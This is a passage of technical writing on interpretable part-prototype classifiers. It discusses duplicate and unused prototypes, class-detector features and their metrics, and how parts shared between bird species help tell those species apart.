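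Duplicates seem much more common when parts are compared by their location on the bird. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, draw a box of fixed size around each prototype's strongest response. For each pair of boxes, they divide the area of overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. Their Distinctiveness Score is 1 minus the average of this fraction over all pairs of prototypes of the correct class. A ProtoPNet with a DINOv2 backbone and five prototypes per species scored only 12%, so its boxes overlapped almost completely. In one of their examples, three of the four most active prototypes are near the wing, much like the earlier example in which the crown was counted three times.

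Zhu and colleagues prevent such duplicates during training. They sort the patches of each species into groups and use each group's average as a prototype. Every patch must belong to exactly one group, and the groups must be about the same size. With five prototypes per species, the score rose to 94% and accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 88.2% for the ProtoPNet. Without the two constraints, the score fell to 49% and accuracy to 9%.

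Parts in different places can still be duplicates in a vote. Two patches from opposite ends of a brown wing do not overlap, but if the program misjudges one, it will probably misjudge the other. Dividing the patches into groups of equal size may make such duplicates more likely. If the wing covers 40% of a bird's patches and there are five groups, the wing will fill about two of them and get two votes. Zhu and colleagues can correct for this because their last layer has learned weights. A designer who wants to count each part equally should also check whether two parts tend to be wrong about the same photographs.

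A training term that keeps prototypes apart can turn potential duplicates into parts that are never used. Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, found many unused prototypes in ProtoryNet, which classifies reviews as positive or negative. ProtoryNet matches each sentence with its most similar prototype sentence, and another network reads the sequence of matches. One model for Amazon reviews started with 200 prototypes, but 92 never matched a sentence in the validation data, while one matched over 40% of the sentences. The researchers suspect that once a few prototypes covered the data, the term pushed the rest away from all the sentences.

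Removing every prototype that matched fewer than 0.5% of sentences left only 14. With the layers after the matching step retrained, accuracy was still 0.918. On five other sets of reviews, between 7 and 23 prototypes were enough. Starting with 100 or 400 prototypes made little difference to the number needed.

The same cut-off would work very badly for birds. With 200 equally common species, a part that only one species has appears in at most 0.5% of the photographs, or fewer if it is sometimes hidden. Removing rarely used parts is reasonable when there are two classes and a lot of text for each, but with many classes it can delete the most distinctive parts. ProtoryNet also does not count its matches, so the result does not show that a method that does would still work after such heavy pruning.

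### When only class-specific parts are left

If a designer removes every part that classes share, each remaining part belongs to a single class. Norrenbrock and colleagues object that such parts tend to be class detectors. Saying that a bird is a Fox Sparrow because the Fox Sparrow feature is active only repeats the answer. They make this objection to PIP-Net, which uses few features per class but has hundreds in total, so each feature can specialise.

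To measure the problem, they take each feature's activations above its lowest value, add them up over the training photographs, and find the share that falls on each class. If $q_{jc}$ is the share of feature $j$ that falls on class $c$, and there are $m$ features, Class-Independence is

$$\tau=1-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_c\,q_{jc}$$

The score is the average share of a feature's activation that falls outside its top class. A feature that responds to only one class scores 0%, and one that responds equally to all 200 species in CUB-200 scores 99.5%. PIP-Net scored 75.6% on CUB-200 and 62.9% on Stanford Cars, while QPM scored 97.0% and 96.5%.

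An average of 24.4% could result from every feature responding equally to about four species, or from a mixture of pure class detectors and widely shared features. Norrenbrock and colleagues report that some of PIP-Net's features have 99% of their activation on one class, so at least some of the features fit their description.

Class-Independence cannot distinguish a class detector from a detector of a rare property. If only one species has a red eye, a red-eye feature will respond only to that species, just as a class detector would. An experimenter could tell them apart by hiding the eye. A red-eye feature should stop responding, whereas a class detector may continue because the rest of the bird is still visible.

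The objection is also weaker when the features are frozen. Removing shared keypoints from keypoint counting would not change DINOv2's tokens, so it could not turn a beak match into a class detector. The risk arises when training still changes the features. For example, ProtoPNet's separation cost penalises a prototype for resembling anything in a photograph of another class.

Even if every remaining part shows a real property, the reader can no longer see how the classes resemble one another. Norrenbrock and colleagues took the 25 pairs of bird species that human annotations describe most similarly and compared the similarity of their weights in each model with their similarity in the annotations. The ratio was 47.9% for QPM but 6.7% for PIP-Net. If two sparrows' lists share no parts, a reader cannot see that the birds differ mainly in the beak.

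Shared parts can also separate classes in combination. Suppose species A has the crown and wing on its list, B the crown and throat, and C the wing and throat. Two species share each part, so removing the shared parts would leave nothing to count. If they are kept, a clear photograph of A scores two points for A and one each for B and C.

Inverse document frequency doesn't account for this because it measures how much a match narrows the set of possible species, not how many pairs of species a part can distinguish. A part that $n$ of 200 species have can distinguish $n(200-n)$ of the 19,900 pairs.

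| Species with the part | Inverse document frequency | Pairs it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.30 | 199 |
| 20 | 2.30 | 3,600 |
| 40 | 1.61 | 6,400 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

A stop list with a limit of twenty species would remove the parts in the third and fourth rows, which separate the most pairs. A part can be almost useless overall and still be the only one that separates a particular pair. If two species share every part except a pale belly, the pale belly must stay, even if a hundred other species have it.

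Before deleting a part, the designer should therefore check that no two species will be left with the same list, and that no species' list will be contained in another's. If species A has the crown and wing and species B has the crown, wing and throat, a photograph of A scores two points for both. QPM avoids both problems by giving every species a different list of the same length.

However, lists made only of shared parts have small margins. If the crown is hidden in the photograph of A, only the wing counts, and A ties with C at one point each. Adding a distinctive beak to each of the three species' lists would raise A's lead in a clear photograph from one point to two. Any one of A's three parts could then be hidden without changing the answer.
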